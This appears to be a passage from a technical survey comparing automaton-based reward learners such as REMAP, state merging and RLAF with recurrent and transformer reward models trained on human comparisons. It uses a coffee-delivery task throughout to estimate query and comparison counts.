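Hsiung and colleagues prove that each counterexample either reveals one more output value or leads to at least one more state. The learner starts with one state and no known output values, and it must be finished once it has all n states and all |Σ_O| output values. So it makes at most n + |Σ_O| − 1 equivalence queries, or five for the four-state coffee machine. With exact equivalence queries, the result is the smallest automaton that agrees with the teacher on every sequence, whereas the counting bound guarantees only a low error rate.

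This also limits the size of the table. If m is the length of the longest counterexample and |Σ| is the size of the alphabet, the table contains at most

(n + m(n + |Σ_O| − 1)) · (1 + |Σ|) · n

distinct sequences. Quicksort takes on the order of N ln N comparisons for N sequences, so with a fixed alphabet and fixed outputs REMAP needs O(mn² ln(mn²)) comparisons, meaning at most some constant multiple of that expression.

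For the full coffee machine, with four states and eight symbols, the formula gives an upper bound of 684 sequences if no counterexample has more than three symbols. The actual table can be much smaller: REMAP needs 135 distinct sequences and three equivalence queries if the solver first guesses 0 and the teacher returns "coffee, office" and then "hazard, coffee, office". REMAP needs the second counterexample to distinguish a failed run from the start, because both have output 0 and still have output 0 after "office".

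Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on 14 tasks from the reward machine literature, with 100 runs on each. Four were errands in OfficeWorld, the grid used in the coffee task, and ten were in CraftWorld, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the agent collects materials and makes tools in a set order. With exact equivalence queries, REMAP always learned the correct automaton. The number of comparisons closely followed the curve 0.2114 · N ln N, where N is the number of distinct sequences in the final table, which gives about 1,460 comparisons for 1,000 sequences. L* would need 1,000 labels to fill a table of that size, so using comparisons instead of labels takes about 1.5 times as many questions.

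The curve can't be right for tables of fewer than about 110 sequences, because there it falls below N − 1, the smallest number of comparisons that can link N sequences into one order. For the 135 sequences of the coffee task, it gives about 140 comparisons, barely above the minimum of 134, so the true number is probably somewhat higher. At ten seconds each, 140 comparisons would take a person only 23 minutes.

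In the sampling version, a bad automaton may happen to pass the teacher's random tests. To keep the total chance of this below d, the kth query gets a share d/2^k of that chance, and the teacher has to test at least

(1/ε)(ln(1/d) + k ln 2)

sequences. With ε = d = 0.05, which gave 74 sequences for the first query, the second and third need up to 88 and 102. The teacher can stop early on finding a mistake, but the last query has to run in full. In the coffee example, that final check alone uses 102 sequences, compared with 135 in the whole table. A count of comparisons that leaves out the equivalence queries could therefore miss close to half of the human work.

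In the experiments with sampling, the share of runs that ended with a correct automaton approached 1 as the teacher tested more sequences per query. An automaton counted as correct only if it classified every sequence in a test set correctly, and these sets contained between about 35,000 and 24.6 million sequences. The sampling version also made many more comparisons than the exact one. In further experiments, Hsiung and colleagues learned sequence classifiers over a two-letter alphabet, including automata with 3, 5, 8, 11 and 14 states.

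### What the teacher has to provide

The teacher in these experiments is a program that runs both sequences through the true automaton and compares the final outputs, so it never makes a mistake. REMAP depends on error-free answers because one false tie merges two variables that should remain separate. *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query* (Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez, 2026) adapts L* to a teacher that gives some wrong labels, but still assumes perfect equivalence queries.

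The program also treats two sequences as equal if they have the same output. A person who wants coffee may prefer a quick delivery to a slow one, or a run that nearly succeeded to one that failed at once. If the person's answers reflect these preferences, the automaton needs more output values and probably more states. If the person has to ignore them, somebody must first explain which differences matter, and that explanation specifies part of the reward.

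REMAP receives the alphabet in advance, and the number of sequences it needs depends heavily on the alphabet's size because it tests every symbol after every beginning listed in its table. If the designers of the coffee task supplied ten propositions instead of three, the same run would need about 18,400 distinct sequences instead of 135, even though the seven extra propositions have no effect on the output. For the same ten propositions, the counting bound was only 710 random comparisons when each state could have at most two rules, but REMAP has no way to use such a limit.

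Many of the sequences may also be impossible to show to anyone. REMAP can combine any symbols in any order, and 72 of the 135 sequences in the table for the coffee task include a moment when two or three propositions are true at once, which never happens on a grid with one thing per cell. Removing the impossible symbols leaves four symbols and 63 sequences, but the designers need to know which symbols are impossible. Even a sequence of possible symbols may be hard to act out for a judge who watches videos. A text description would be easier to produce, if the judge can work from one.

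The teacher must give the true output with each counterexample. This is easy in a task with two outputs, where a person only has to say whether the coffee arrived. It is much harder when the outputs are numbers such as 0.3 and 0.7, which is why people use comparisons. QUINTIC, a later algorithm from *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024), also works when the teacher says only that the proposed value is wrong, although the constraint solver then tends to take longer.

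QUINTIC also addresses a more basic difference between REMAP and neural reward models. REMAP ranks sequences by their final output, whereas the usual Bradley–Terry reward model ranks them by the sum of the rewards along the way. When sequences are ranked by sums, comparisons may not show whether two states have the same output. Suppose trajectory A is ahead of trajectory B both before and after the last step, and both earn a positive reward on that step. A's last reward could be larger than B's, smaller or equal. Since the learner can't simply unify variables, QUINTIC guesses which are equal, builds an automaton from the guess, and backtracks if the guess is wrong.

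It learned all 25 test automata, with 100 runs per setting, whether the teacher ranked sequences by sums, discounted sums, products or final outputs. On average it needed at least as many comparisons as REMAP on every automaton, and often much more solver time. Learning is therefore harder when preferences follow the total reward, even if the teacher makes no errors. If REMAP's query counts were compared with those of a network trained on summed rewards, the automaton learner would have the easier problem.

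Equivalence queries are still the hardest for a person to answer. *PALS* (Fishell, Kouteili and colleagues) extends L* to learn policies for games and uses a tree search to look for behaviour that the teacher prefers to the current proposal. When a simulator is available, this search could replace some human checking, but only if a program can also access the teacher's preferences.

### Trading labels for comparisons

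Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, let the learner ask for both labels and comparisons. Their automata accept good sequences and reject bad ones. The method assumes only that the teacher never prefers a bad sequence to a good one, so the teacher may prefer one good sequence to another or find two sequences incomparable. A preference for y over x therefore rules out only the automata that accept x and reject y. This assumption is closer to how people judge than REMAP's rule for ties, but it makes each answer less informative.

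At each step, a solver finds two automata that fit all the answers so far, and the learner picks up to four sequences that tell them apart. It uses these to form one membership query and one comparison, each chosen to rule out as many candidates as possible in the worst case. It then picks between the two questions by weighing the effort each requires against the information it is expected to provide, estimated partly from how useful each type of question has been so far. Equivalence queries check the final result.

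In the main experiment, a robot had to learn that after stepping in water it must visit a dryer before it recharges. Shah and colleagues set the cost of a comparison at 1 and varied the cost of a label. Each time the label cost doubled, the mixed learner asked for fewer labels and made an average of 2.03 extra comparisons for each label it gave up. L* needed 11 labels and two equivalence queries on this task. The mixed learner could learn it with fewer labels, for instance when a label cost four times as much as a comparison, but it asked more questions in total.

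The exchange rate between labels and comparisons varies widely between tasks. Shah and colleagues also tested the learner on the Tomita languages, a common benchmark of seven small automata. The table shows the results. Its last two columns count each label as eight comparisons and leave out equivalence queries, whose number was the same either way.

| Tomita language | Labels if comparisons are unavailable | Labels if both are available | Comparisons if both are available | Cost with labels only | Cost with both |
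|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 29 | 28 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 56 | 36 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 58 | 38 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 133 | 139 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 91 | 43 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 54 | 47 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 150 | 176 |

On language 5, the learner saved one label for every 1.3 comparisons. On language 7, it took 12 comparisons to save one label, and the comparisons added more work than they saved, even though Shah and colleagues designed the teacher's preferences for this test to be informative. For example, when two bad sequences both ended in a hopeless state, the teacher preferred the one that took longer to get there.

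These are small numbers of questions, but the learner again relied heavily on equivalence queries. On a 40-state automaton that counts the length of a sequence, it made an average of 22.6 equivalence queries, 11.3 membership queries and 31.4 comparisons at the same cost ratio. A program that knew the true automaton answered all the equivalence queries.

### How much of the saving comes from choosing the questions

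REMAP used about 140 comparisons on the coffee task, while the counting bound is about 1,000 random comparisons. That is about seven times as many, or about four times if the 102 sequences in the final check also count as human answers. Both figures are for automata, so the automaton's form can't explain the difference. Most of it comes from choosing which sequences to compare, and some comes from the looseness of the bound.

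Choosing which sequences to compare is especially valuable in a task like this one. Hsiung and colleagues sample sequences with an average length of five, and each symbol is equally likely. About 8% of random sequences in the coffee task are then deliveries, so 86% of random pairs are ties. A network or an automaton learner trained on random pairs would use most of its comparisons on these ties.

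A neural learner can also choose which sequences to compare, but it needs a measure of its own uncertainty. This commonly comes from training several networks and finding pairs of sequences on which they disagree. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes these ensembles and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single network, as the main tools that have made active learning possible for neural reward models.

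Reported savings in preference data range from very large to none. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024), a reward model trained on an actively chosen 5% of the samples was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%, so active selection needed at most one-eighth as many samples for the same accuracy. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) reports high performance with far fewer queries, and finds that the result depends strongly on how uncertainty is estimated and used. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports consistent improvements over earlier methods from selecting pairs with nearly equal rewards.

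*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) gives the largest figure, projecting that its methods could make human feedback up to 1,000 times as efficient as in standard training on a fixed dataset. That gain can't be credited to the choice of questions alone, because the methods also include online learning, in which the language model keeps improving as feedback comes in.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit from active selection in online DPO, which trains a language model directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. The experiments covered one selection strategy, two datasets and models with up to 7 billion parameters. The paper's explanation is that pretraining already captures much of what people prefer, and that the models' own responses provide a rich enough set of pairs. A small network trained from scratch on a task where most random pairs are ties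 might have neither advantage, so active selection could matter more there.

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports smaller reductions in the number of queries in a simulation. To reduce its error on preferences to 10%, the learner needed 958 random queries, 563 queries chosen for their expected information, or 413 chosen by a method called Boundary Lookahead. The best method therefore needed fewer queries than random choice by a factor of 2.3. As the number of outcome features grew, the information-based method lost its advantage and eventually did worse than random choice. The reward models were linear functions and Gaussian processes, so these results show the effect of choosing queries for models that are neither automata nor neural networks.

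Representing the reward as an automaton makes it easier to choose which sequences to compare. A program can quickly find a sequence to which two automata assign different rewards, or prove that none exists. With two neural networks, the learner has to search for such a sequence and may miss one. A learner that picks pairs with nearly equal predicted rewards may also keep picking ties. Two successful deliveries, for example, have equal rewards, so comparing them again teaches it nothing. Picking pairs on which several networks' predictions differ works better, because it can avoid ties that all the networks already predict.

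Any model can learn from the answers to the questions REMAP chooses. Training a network on the same 135 sequences and their order would show how much the automaton's form contributes beyond the choice of data. Training an automaton learner on random comparisons from the same teacher would measure the effect of that choice. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) learns an automaton from comparisons it doesn't choose and leaves choosing pairs actively to future work. Until somebody runs both tests on one task, a sevenfold reduction in data from REMAP is no evidence that automata need less data than networks, because choosing the questions has reduced the data neural reward models need by about as much.

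## Automata fitted to a fixed set of comparisons, or supplied in advance

REMAP, the method of Hsiung and colleagues, can query any sequence of symbols. But often the comparisons already exist, or people can judge only the trajectories that an agent produces. The learner then has to find an automaton that fits a fixed set of comparisons. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, by Hazhar Rahmani and Jie Fu (2025), gives a fast method for this and a condition on the data under which it finds the correct automaton.

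### An automaton for partly ordered preferences

Rahmani and Fu's preference automaton works like a Moore machine, except that each state has a rank instead of a numerical output, and the ranks need only be partially ordered. Two words are compared by the ranks of the states where they end. The word with the higher rank is preferred, and equal ranks mean a tie. If the order doesn't relate the two ranks, the words are incomparable, a result the Bradley–Terry model can't express.

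Their example is a robot bee that pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. The best outcome (rank A) is to start with tulips and then pollinate at least one other type. The worst (rank D) is to pollinate nothing, only daisies or only orchids. Between them are two incomparable outcomes: pollinating two types but not starting with tulips (rank B), and pollinating only tulips (rank C). If pollinating a third type doesn't change the rank, six states are enough.

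| State | Rank | Tulip | Daisy | Orchid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | D | tulips only | daisies only | orchids only |
| tulips only | C | tulips only | tulips first | tulips first |
| daisies only | D | mixed | daisies only | mixed |
| orchids only | D | mixed | mixed | orchids only |
| tulips first | A | tulips first | tulips first | tulips first |
| mixed | B | mixed | mixed | mixed |

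The preference depends on order, because "tulip, daisy" has rank A and "daisy, tulip" has rank B.

### Why finding the smallest automaton is hard

The low bounds for an automaton of unknown size assumed a learner that returns the smallest machine that fits. Rahmani and Fu prove that this search is NP-complete by reducing an older NP-hard problem to it. The older problem is to decide, given a set of good strings, a set of bad strings and a number k, whether some automaton with at most k states accepts all the good strings and rejects all the bad ones.

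The proof turns the labels into comparisons. Every two good strings tie, every two bad strings tie, and every good string ranks above every bad one. If an automaton with k states separates the labelled strings, it fits all the comparisons once its accepting states are given a high rank and its other states a low rank. Conversely, suppose a preference automaton with k states fits the comparisons. Because tied strings end in states of equal rank, the good strings all end in states of one rank and the bad strings all end in states of a lower rank. Marking the states with the good strings' rank as accepting gives an automaton that separates the labelled strings.

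The two questions therefore always have the same answer. The number of comparisons grows only with the square of the number of strings, so a fast method for comparisons would also give a fast method for labels. The search is no harder than NP-complete, because a computer can quickly check a proposed automaton by running every string through it.

The proof uses only two ranks and no incomparable pairs, so the difficulty doesn't come from the partial order. The problem is already hard in the worst case for tasks with two outputs, such as coffee delivery, though some sets of comparisons make the search easy.

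### State merging on six words

Rahmani and Fu adapt RPNI, a 1992 method for learning automata from labelled strings. The learner first groups words that tie, gives each group its own rank, and works out which groups beat which. It then builds a tree with one node for every prefix of every word. Going from the shortest prefix to the longest, it tries to merge each node with an earlier one. Merged nodes must lead to the same state on the same next symbol, so one merge can force others. If any of these merges would put words of different ranks in one state, the learner undoes the whole attempt.

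Suppose the data for the coffee task, with no hazards and only two symbols, contain six words: "coffee", "office", "coffee, office", "coffee, coffee, office", "coffee, office, coffee" and "coffee, office, office". Five comparisons are enough to link them. The first two words tie, the last four tie, and "coffee, office" is preferred to "office".

| Node | Joined to | What the attempt implies | Result |
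|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | (empty) | "office" and "coffee, office" would have equal rank | rejected, new state |
| office | (empty) | no conflict | accepted |
| coffee, coffee | (empty) | "office" and "coffee, coffee, office" would have equal rank | rejected |
| coffee, coffee | coffee | "coffee, office" and "coffee, coffee, office" would have equal rank, as they do | accepted |
| coffee, office | (empty), then coffee | a high and a low rank would share a state | rejected twice, new state |
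| coffee, office, coffee | coffee, office | no conflict, after two rejections | accepted |
| coffee, office, office | coffee, office | no conflict, after two rejections | accepted |

The result is the correct three-state automaton. REMAP needed 11 sequences and two equivalence queries for the same task, but only someone who already knew the automaton would have picked exactly these six words.

Without the word "coffee" in the data, no comparison shows that fetching coffee is worse than delivering it, so the learner can merge "coffee, office" with "coffee" without a conflict. The resulting two-state automaton treats an agent that picks up coffee and stops as if it had made a delivery. It fits every remaining comparison and is smaller than the correct automaton.

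### What the data must contain

A characteristic sample is a set of comparisons from which this method is certain to recover the smallest correct automaton. Rahmani and Fu give four conditions, which start from the shortest word that reaches each state.

1. Each of these shortest words, extended by each symbol in turn, must be the beginning of some word in the data. This covers every transition.
2. Whenever a shortest word and one of these extensions lead to different states, the data must contain both of them followed by the same continuation, and the comparisons must show that the two completed words differ in rank.
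3. At least one word in the data must end in each state.
4. The comparisons must be enough to derive every tie and every strict preference among the words, directly or through a chain of other answers.

The first condition requires 19 beginnings for the garden automaton, including the empty one. The second requires the data to separate 80 pairs of these beginnings. The full coffee machine, with four states and eight symbols, requires 33 beginnings.

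Ordinary records of an agent's behaviour can easily miss some of these, even if the designers leave impossible symbols out of the alphabet. Failures are especially hard to cover. To separate the failed state from the start, the data must include a word such as "hazard, coffee, office", in which the agent breaks a decoration and then continues to the office. If each episode ends at the first broken decoration, the data can't include such a word. A well-trained agent may also rarely enter failed states.

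The conditions refer to the true automaton, so a learner can't check whether its data satisfy them. Rahmani and Fu could check because they generated the data from a known automaton.

### The garden experiment

A program generated random words. At each step it added a tulip, a daisy or an orchid, or stopped, each with probability 0.25. It made ten samples of each size, from 50 to 700 words. One version of the experiment compared each word with a third of the others in its sample, and another compared it with half of them. The answers came from the true automaton and contained no mistakes.

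The comparison counts below are minimums, which assume that a comparison counts towards the quota of both its words.

| Words | Comparisons, one third | Characteristic samples | Correct automata | Comparisons, one half | Characteristic samples | Correct automata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 400 | 0 | 1 | 600 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1,700 | 0 | 3 | 2,500 | 0 | 3 |
| 200 | 6,700 | 3 | 6 | 10,000 | 9 | 9 |
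| 300 | 15,000 | 3 | 3 | 22,000 | 7 | 7 |
| 400 | 27,000 | 4 | 4 | 40,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 500 | 42,000 | 4 | 4 | 62,000 | 9 | 9 |
| 600 | 60,000 | 8 | 8 | 90,000 | 9 | 9 |
| 700 | 82,000 | 8 | 9 | 122,000 | 10 | 10 |

The largest samples took only 40 seconds on an ordinary computer, but the number of comparisons would be a problem for a person answering them. The smallest setting that recovered the automaton nine times out of ten used at least 10,000 comparisons, which would take about 28 hours at ten seconds each.

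In the first version, the number of correct automata fell from six to three as the samples grew from 200 to 300 words. Some of this drop may be chance, since each row has only ten samples. But from 300 words on, every sample that wasn't characteristic failed the fourth condition, probably because some outcomes are rare. There is only one tulips-only word of each length, so a sample contains few of them. If a sample has five, and the program compares each word with a random third of the others, each of the five has about a 20% chance of not being compared with any of the other four. The learner then has no evidence that the word ties with them and may give it its own rank, which produces extra states. The chance is about 6% if the program compares each word with half of the others.

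A learner that chose its own pairs could avoid this by keeping one representative word for each rank and comparing each new word with the representatives until it found a tie. With four ranks, it would need fewer than 800 comparisons to derive every relation among 200 words, instead of 10,000. Rahmani and Fu's method, however, takes all its comparisons at once and has to start over whenever a new one arrives.

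The counting bound gives a similar figure for random pairs. For a six-state automaton with three symbols and four partly ordered ranks, about 980 independent comparisons guarantee an error rate of at most 5%. The experiment set a harder goal by counting only exactly correct automata, since an automaton with one wrong transition might still predict most comparisons. But the bound also assumes that the learner finds an automaton that fits, and state merging is faster at the expense of needing somewhat more data. The experiment didn't include a neural model trained on the same words, so it can't show whether 10,000 comparisons is many or few for this preference.

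### A weighted automaton built from people's answers

In the garden experiment, a program gave the answers. *Human Feedback Guided Reinforcement Learning for Unknown Temporal Tasks* (Smith and Wang, 2025) instead uses people's comparisons to build a weighted finite automaton, which then tracks an agent's progress and guides its training. Smith and Wang test the method in Minigrid, a set of small grid worlds with objects such as keys and doors.

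A weighted finite automaton keeps its memory as a vector with one number per state. Each symbol has a matrix, and the score of a word is

score = aᵀ M₁ M₂ … M_T b,

where a is the starting vector, M_t is the matrix of the symbol at step t, and b turns the final vector into a score. If a has a single 1, and every row of every matrix has a single 1 and otherwise zeros, this is an ordinary automaton. With arbitrary numbers, it is a recurrent network whose update is linear, so it lies between the two kinds of reward model. It can count, for example. Two states are enough for a word's score to equal the number of times the agent visits the office. A reward machine can match this by adding up a reward for each visit, but an automaton that reads its score off the final state can't, because it has only finitely many outputs. The price is more to learn, because n states need n² numbers per symbol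 instead of n table entries.

The spectral method is one way to fit such an automaton. The learner makes a table with beginnings as rows and continuations as columns, and fills each cell with the score of the completed word. Here is part of the table for the coffee task with hazards.

| Beginning | Nothing more | "office" | "coffee, office" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| coffee | 0 | 1 | 1 |
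| coffee, office | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| hazard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The number of states needed is the rank of the complete table, meaning the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a linear combination of the others. Here it is three, one fewer than for the ordinary automaton, because a vector of zeros can represent failure. A standard matrix factorization then gives the weights. *WFA-IRL* (2021) uses this method in Minigrid on tasks such as picking up a key, opening a door and reaching a goal. For each task it learns from 32 expert demonstrations and 128 failed runs scored 0.

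Comparisons make this harder, because the table needs numbers and comparisons give only an order. With two outputs, the learner can use 0 and 1. But suppose a person prefers more deliveries to fewer. Starting from zero deliveries, scores that double with each delivery (1, 2, 4, 8, ...) need one state, while scores that rise by one (0, 1, 2, 3, ...) need two. Both sets of scores give the same comparisons, so the number of states in a weighted automaton depends partly on how the learner turns preferences into scores.

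Smith and Wang don't explain in their abstract how they do this. They report that their method used limited feedback and let agents learn ordered tasks that the agents would otherwise have failed to learn. This is evidence, of a kind simulated teachers can't provide, that people's answers can produce a working automaton. The abstract doesn't give the number of participants or comparisons, or any baselines or scores, so we can't estimate from it how much human effort the automaton saved.

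### An automaton that supplies the preferences

In RLAF, nobody has to learn the automaton. Alinejad and colleagues write it by hand, and a program uses it to rank trajectories in place of a human judge. The main ranking rule is

score(τ) = w_s N_s(τ) − w_d d(τ),

where N_s is the number of subgoals completed in the right order, d is the distance to the next one, and w_s is much larger than w_d. In the coffee task, an agent that stops with coffee in hand would beat one that stops next to the coffee machine without any.

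The reward model learns from pairs ranked this way. Its loss for a pair is max(0, m − (R(τ₁) − R(τ₀))), where τ₁ is the better trajectory. The loss is zero once the better trajectory's reward exceeds the other's by the margin m. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this loss makes no assumption about how often a judge makes mistakes. A static version learns the reward once, from a random policy's trajectories. A dynamic version keeps collecting new trajectories and updating the reward as the policy improves.

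The experiments cover six environments.

| Environment | Setting | Required order |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft Iron Sword Quest | 5 × 5 grid | wood, stone and iron tools in a strict sequence |
| Dungeon Quest | 7 × 7 grid | key before chest, sword and shield before dragon |
| Blind Craftsman | 6 × 6 grid | alternate between wood and factory until three tools are ready, then home |
| Minecraft Building Bridge | 8 × 8 grid | wood and iron in either order, then factory |
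| Mountain Car Collection | 20 positions on hilly ground, limited energy | power cell, sensor array, data crystal, base station |
| Warehouse Robotics | 12-dimensional state | get scanner, scan, return scanner, collect item, deliver |

In the last two environments, the state already contains part of the history. The mountain car's state has a flag for each of three items it has collected, and the warehouse robot's has flags for completed tasks. These flags record much of what the automaton would otherwise have to track, as a "carrying coffee" flag does in the corridor, so these environments are weaker tests of memory than one would expect from the automata.

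Alinejad and colleagues compare the two versions with four baselines. The first is a hand-made reward of 3 for each subgoal in the right order and 9 for finishing, with penalties for subgoals out of order and for each step. The second, reward shaping, gives 1 for each subgoal and subtracts 0.1 for other steps. The third is a reward machine, which gives the same amounts according to the main text, but 5 for each subgoal and 10 for finishing according to an appendix. The fourth, LPOPL, starts from a formula in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "eventually coffee, and after that eventually the office". It turns the formula into an automaton and adds a bonus or penalty based on a potential, which depends on how far the agent is from completing it. The paper describes this potential as higher for states nearer to completion, but the printed formula makes it higher for states farther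 away, which put the baseline at a disadvantage if the code follows the formula.

The dynamic version had the highest reward per environment step in two of the four grid worlds after enough training. In the other two, both versions were competitive and often ahead. Both beat all the baselines in the mountain car and warehouse tasks.

The learned reward's rankings reflect the distance to the next subgoal, so the agent can get useful guidance at almost every step. This advantage has little to do with learning from preferences, and none of the four baselines includes that distance. A reward machine with a small bonus for moving towards the next subgoal would be a fairer comparison.

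A second ranking rule scores a trajectory by adding up the values of its automaton transitions instead of using distances. Each transition's value is averaged from the experience of an agent already trained on the task. To check the rule, Alinejad and colleagues took 200 unfinished trajectories in Dungeon Quest and ran a trained policy 50 times from the end of each. The success rate was 0.94 from the endpoints of trajectories that scored above the median and 0.73 from the others, so the score does track progress. The check did not test whether people would give the same rankings or measure how many rankings a model needs.

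RLAF's reward model takes the automaton's current state as input, so it only has to learn the rewards, but there can still be many of them. On a 10 × 10 grid with four actions and four automaton states, a table of these rewards has 1,600 entries, while the coffee reward machine has 32. By the VC measure, learning that table could take more comparisons than learning the whole coffee automaton from scratch, since the automaton's capacity is at most 68 bits. Supplying the states therefore saves the most data when the reward depends only on the automaton's state and the current symbol.

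The missing experiment would be easy to run, because the automaton can label any number of comparisons without human input. One could train a recurrent network or a transformer, such as Kim and colleagues' Preference Transformer, on the same ranked trajectories without the automaton's state, and count how many more pairs it needs to reach the same accuracy. The difference would measure how much preference data the supplied states save, but would not account for the effort of writing the automaton.

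The table below compares these designs with the two that choose their own questions. Four of the five studies don't use a network that reads the history as a baseline, and Smith and Wang's abstract doesn't mention any baseline.

| Study | Who supplies the propositions | Who supplies the states | Who answers | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsiung and colleagues (REMAP) | designers | the learner, from chosen comparisons and equivalence queries | a program with the true automaton | no neural model |
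| Shah and colleagues | designers | the learner, from chosen labels and comparisons | a program with the true automaton | learning from labels alone |
| Rahmani and Fu | designers | the learner, by state merging | a program with the true automaton | none |
| Smith and Wang | not stated in the abstract | the learner, as a weighted automaton | people | not stated in the abstract |
| Alinejad and colleagues (RLAF) | designers | designers | the supplied automaton | hand-made reward, reward shaping, reward machine, LPOPL |

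## Transformer and recurrent reward models trained on human comparisons

No known study trains an automaton and a neural sequence model on the same preferences. The closest is *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023), which compared traffic rules written in temporal logic with two standard preference learners. One rule requires a car to come to a full stop at a stop sign. The rule's formula gives each trajectory a score, positive if the car obeys and negative if it doesn't. Learning only adjusts the weights on parts of the formula, and the weights stay positive, so it can change which legal stop scores highest but can never rank an illegal trajectory above a legal one.

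In each of two scenarios, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing, eight people each compared 50 pairs of legal trajectories. The models were trained on 35 of each person's pairs and predicted their answers on the other 15. At the stop sign, the weighted formula predicted 77.0% of the answers correctly, compared with 75.7% for a Bradley–Terry model and 76.7% for a support vector machine, a standard classifier. At the crossing, the figures were 91.4%, 88.4% and 88.7%.

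The formula had a much larger advantage on pairs with one legal and one illegal trajectory. In a test with one participant's data, the Bradley–Terry model chose the legal trajectory in 40% of these pairs and the support vector machine in 31%. With 50 such pairs in the training data, they reached 87% and 100%. The formula chose the legal trajectory every time without training on any. Supplying the structure therefore removed the need for comparisons to learn the rule, but it helped little in predicting the preferences people expressed.

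This result provides little evidence about automata, because neither of the two standard learners was a network that reads a sequence. Both saw only summary features of each trajectory, such as its strength in five frequency bands. Karagulle and colleagues also say that even 50 pairs could overwhelm a participant. The counting bound for the coffee task is much higher, at 1,000 pairs.

### Recurrent models with a hidden state

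Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, designed the recurrent reward model that Kim and colleagues later used as a baseline. In multiple-instance learning, each label belongs to a whole bag of items, and the model has to work out what each item contributed. Here the bag is a trajectory and the items are its steps. The total score G of a trajectory is

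G(τ) = Σ_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), where h_{t+1} = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t).

The hidden state h is the model's memory, and δ updates it after each step. The same formula describes an automaton reward model if h can take only finitely many values. In these recurrent models, h is a pair of real numbers, and an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps) learns the update.

The three recurrent designs differ in how h affects the reward:

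- The simplest design predicts the total from the final hidden state alone. The reward for a step is the difference between the totals it predicts before and after that step.
- Another design computes a reward from the hidden state at every step and adds the rewards up.
- The skip-connection design also computes a reward at every step, but from both the hidden state and the features of the current step. The hidden state then only has to store what the current step doesn't show.

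Early and colleagues tested these designs on five tasks in which the reward depends on something missing from the environment's state. In the first four, an agent moves around a square and earns reward in a treasure zone. In the fifth, a spacecraft must land, stay on its pad for 50 steps, take off and hover. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted totals. Each task's definition determines how many states an automaton would need.

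| Task | What the model has to remember | Automaton states needed | Error without memory | Error with the skip-connection LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | whether the agent has collected the key | 2 | 7.76 | 0.39 |
| Charger | how long the agent has charged, up to 50 steps | 51 | 7.78 | 0.13 |
| Timer | whether 50 steps have passed | 51 | 130.8 | 0.61 |
| Moving treasure | where the treasure is on its way back and forth | about 80 | 22.2 | 5.31 |
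| Lunar Lander | how long the craft has been on the pad, up to 50 steps | 51 | 2.30 | 0.50 |

These tasks clearly need memory, and the LSTM learned to retain the information they require. Training was not always reliable, though. Many of the recurrent models for Lunar Lander got stuck at an error of about 2.1, so the figures for that task average only the best five of ten runs.

The models also had very informative data. A program labelled every trajectory with its exact total reward, for 5,000 trajectories in each of the first four tasks and 9,762 in Lunar Lander. Exact totals for 5,000 trajectories determine the answers to all 12.5 million comparisons between them. Early and colleagues note that people find such labels harder to give than comparisons, and leave learning from comparisons to future work. They also balanced the outcomes, so that in the Key task half of the trajectories reached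 the treasure with the key, a quarter collected only the key and a quarter never collected it. Since each task had one dataset of fixed size, the results don't show how few labels would have been enough.

Labels were swapped between trajectories to test robustness. On nearly every measure, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before the skip-connection model did as badly as the memoryless model did with clean labels.

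In the final test, agents trained on the learned rewards and also received the LSTM's hidden state as an input. Agents with the skip-connection model came closest to the performance of agents given the true reward and true hidden state, and did better than them on the Timer and Lunar Lander tasks. Agents with the true reward but no hidden state did poorly, so a reward model with memory is of limited use to an agent that doesn't receive the model's hidden state.

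### How Preference Transformer scores a clip

Kim and colleagues trained their model on comparisons made by people. Preference Transformer scores a clip of H steps in four stages.

1. A causal transformer reads the states and actions and produces one vector for each step. The vector for step t depends only on the steps up to t.
2. A preference attention layer turns each vector into a reward r_t, which is a single number, and two further vectors, a query q_t and a key k_t.
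3. The layer compares every query with every key. For each query, a softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The average weight that step t receives from all H queries is its importance, w_t.
4. The score of the clip is Σ_t w_t r_t, which takes the place of R(τ) in the Bradley–Terry formula.

The reward r_t can depend on the past, while the weight w_t can depend on the whole clip, including later steps. Suppose a clip has four steps with rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It scores 0.25 with equal weights, but 0.7 if the layer gives the third step a weight of 0.7. A brief event, such as a fall, can therefore decide the comparison. If r_t does not depend on the past and every w_t is equal, the model reduces to the usual memoryless one, apart from a constant factor.

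The agent learns without the weights. It receives only r_t, which the model computes from the last 100 steps, so it maximizes the unweighted sum of the rewards, even though the reward model's training fitted the weighted sum to people's answers. The window also limits the model's memory, so the model cannot distinguish an agent that picked up coffee 150 steps ago from one that never did, whereas an automaton stays in the *has coffee* state indefinitely.

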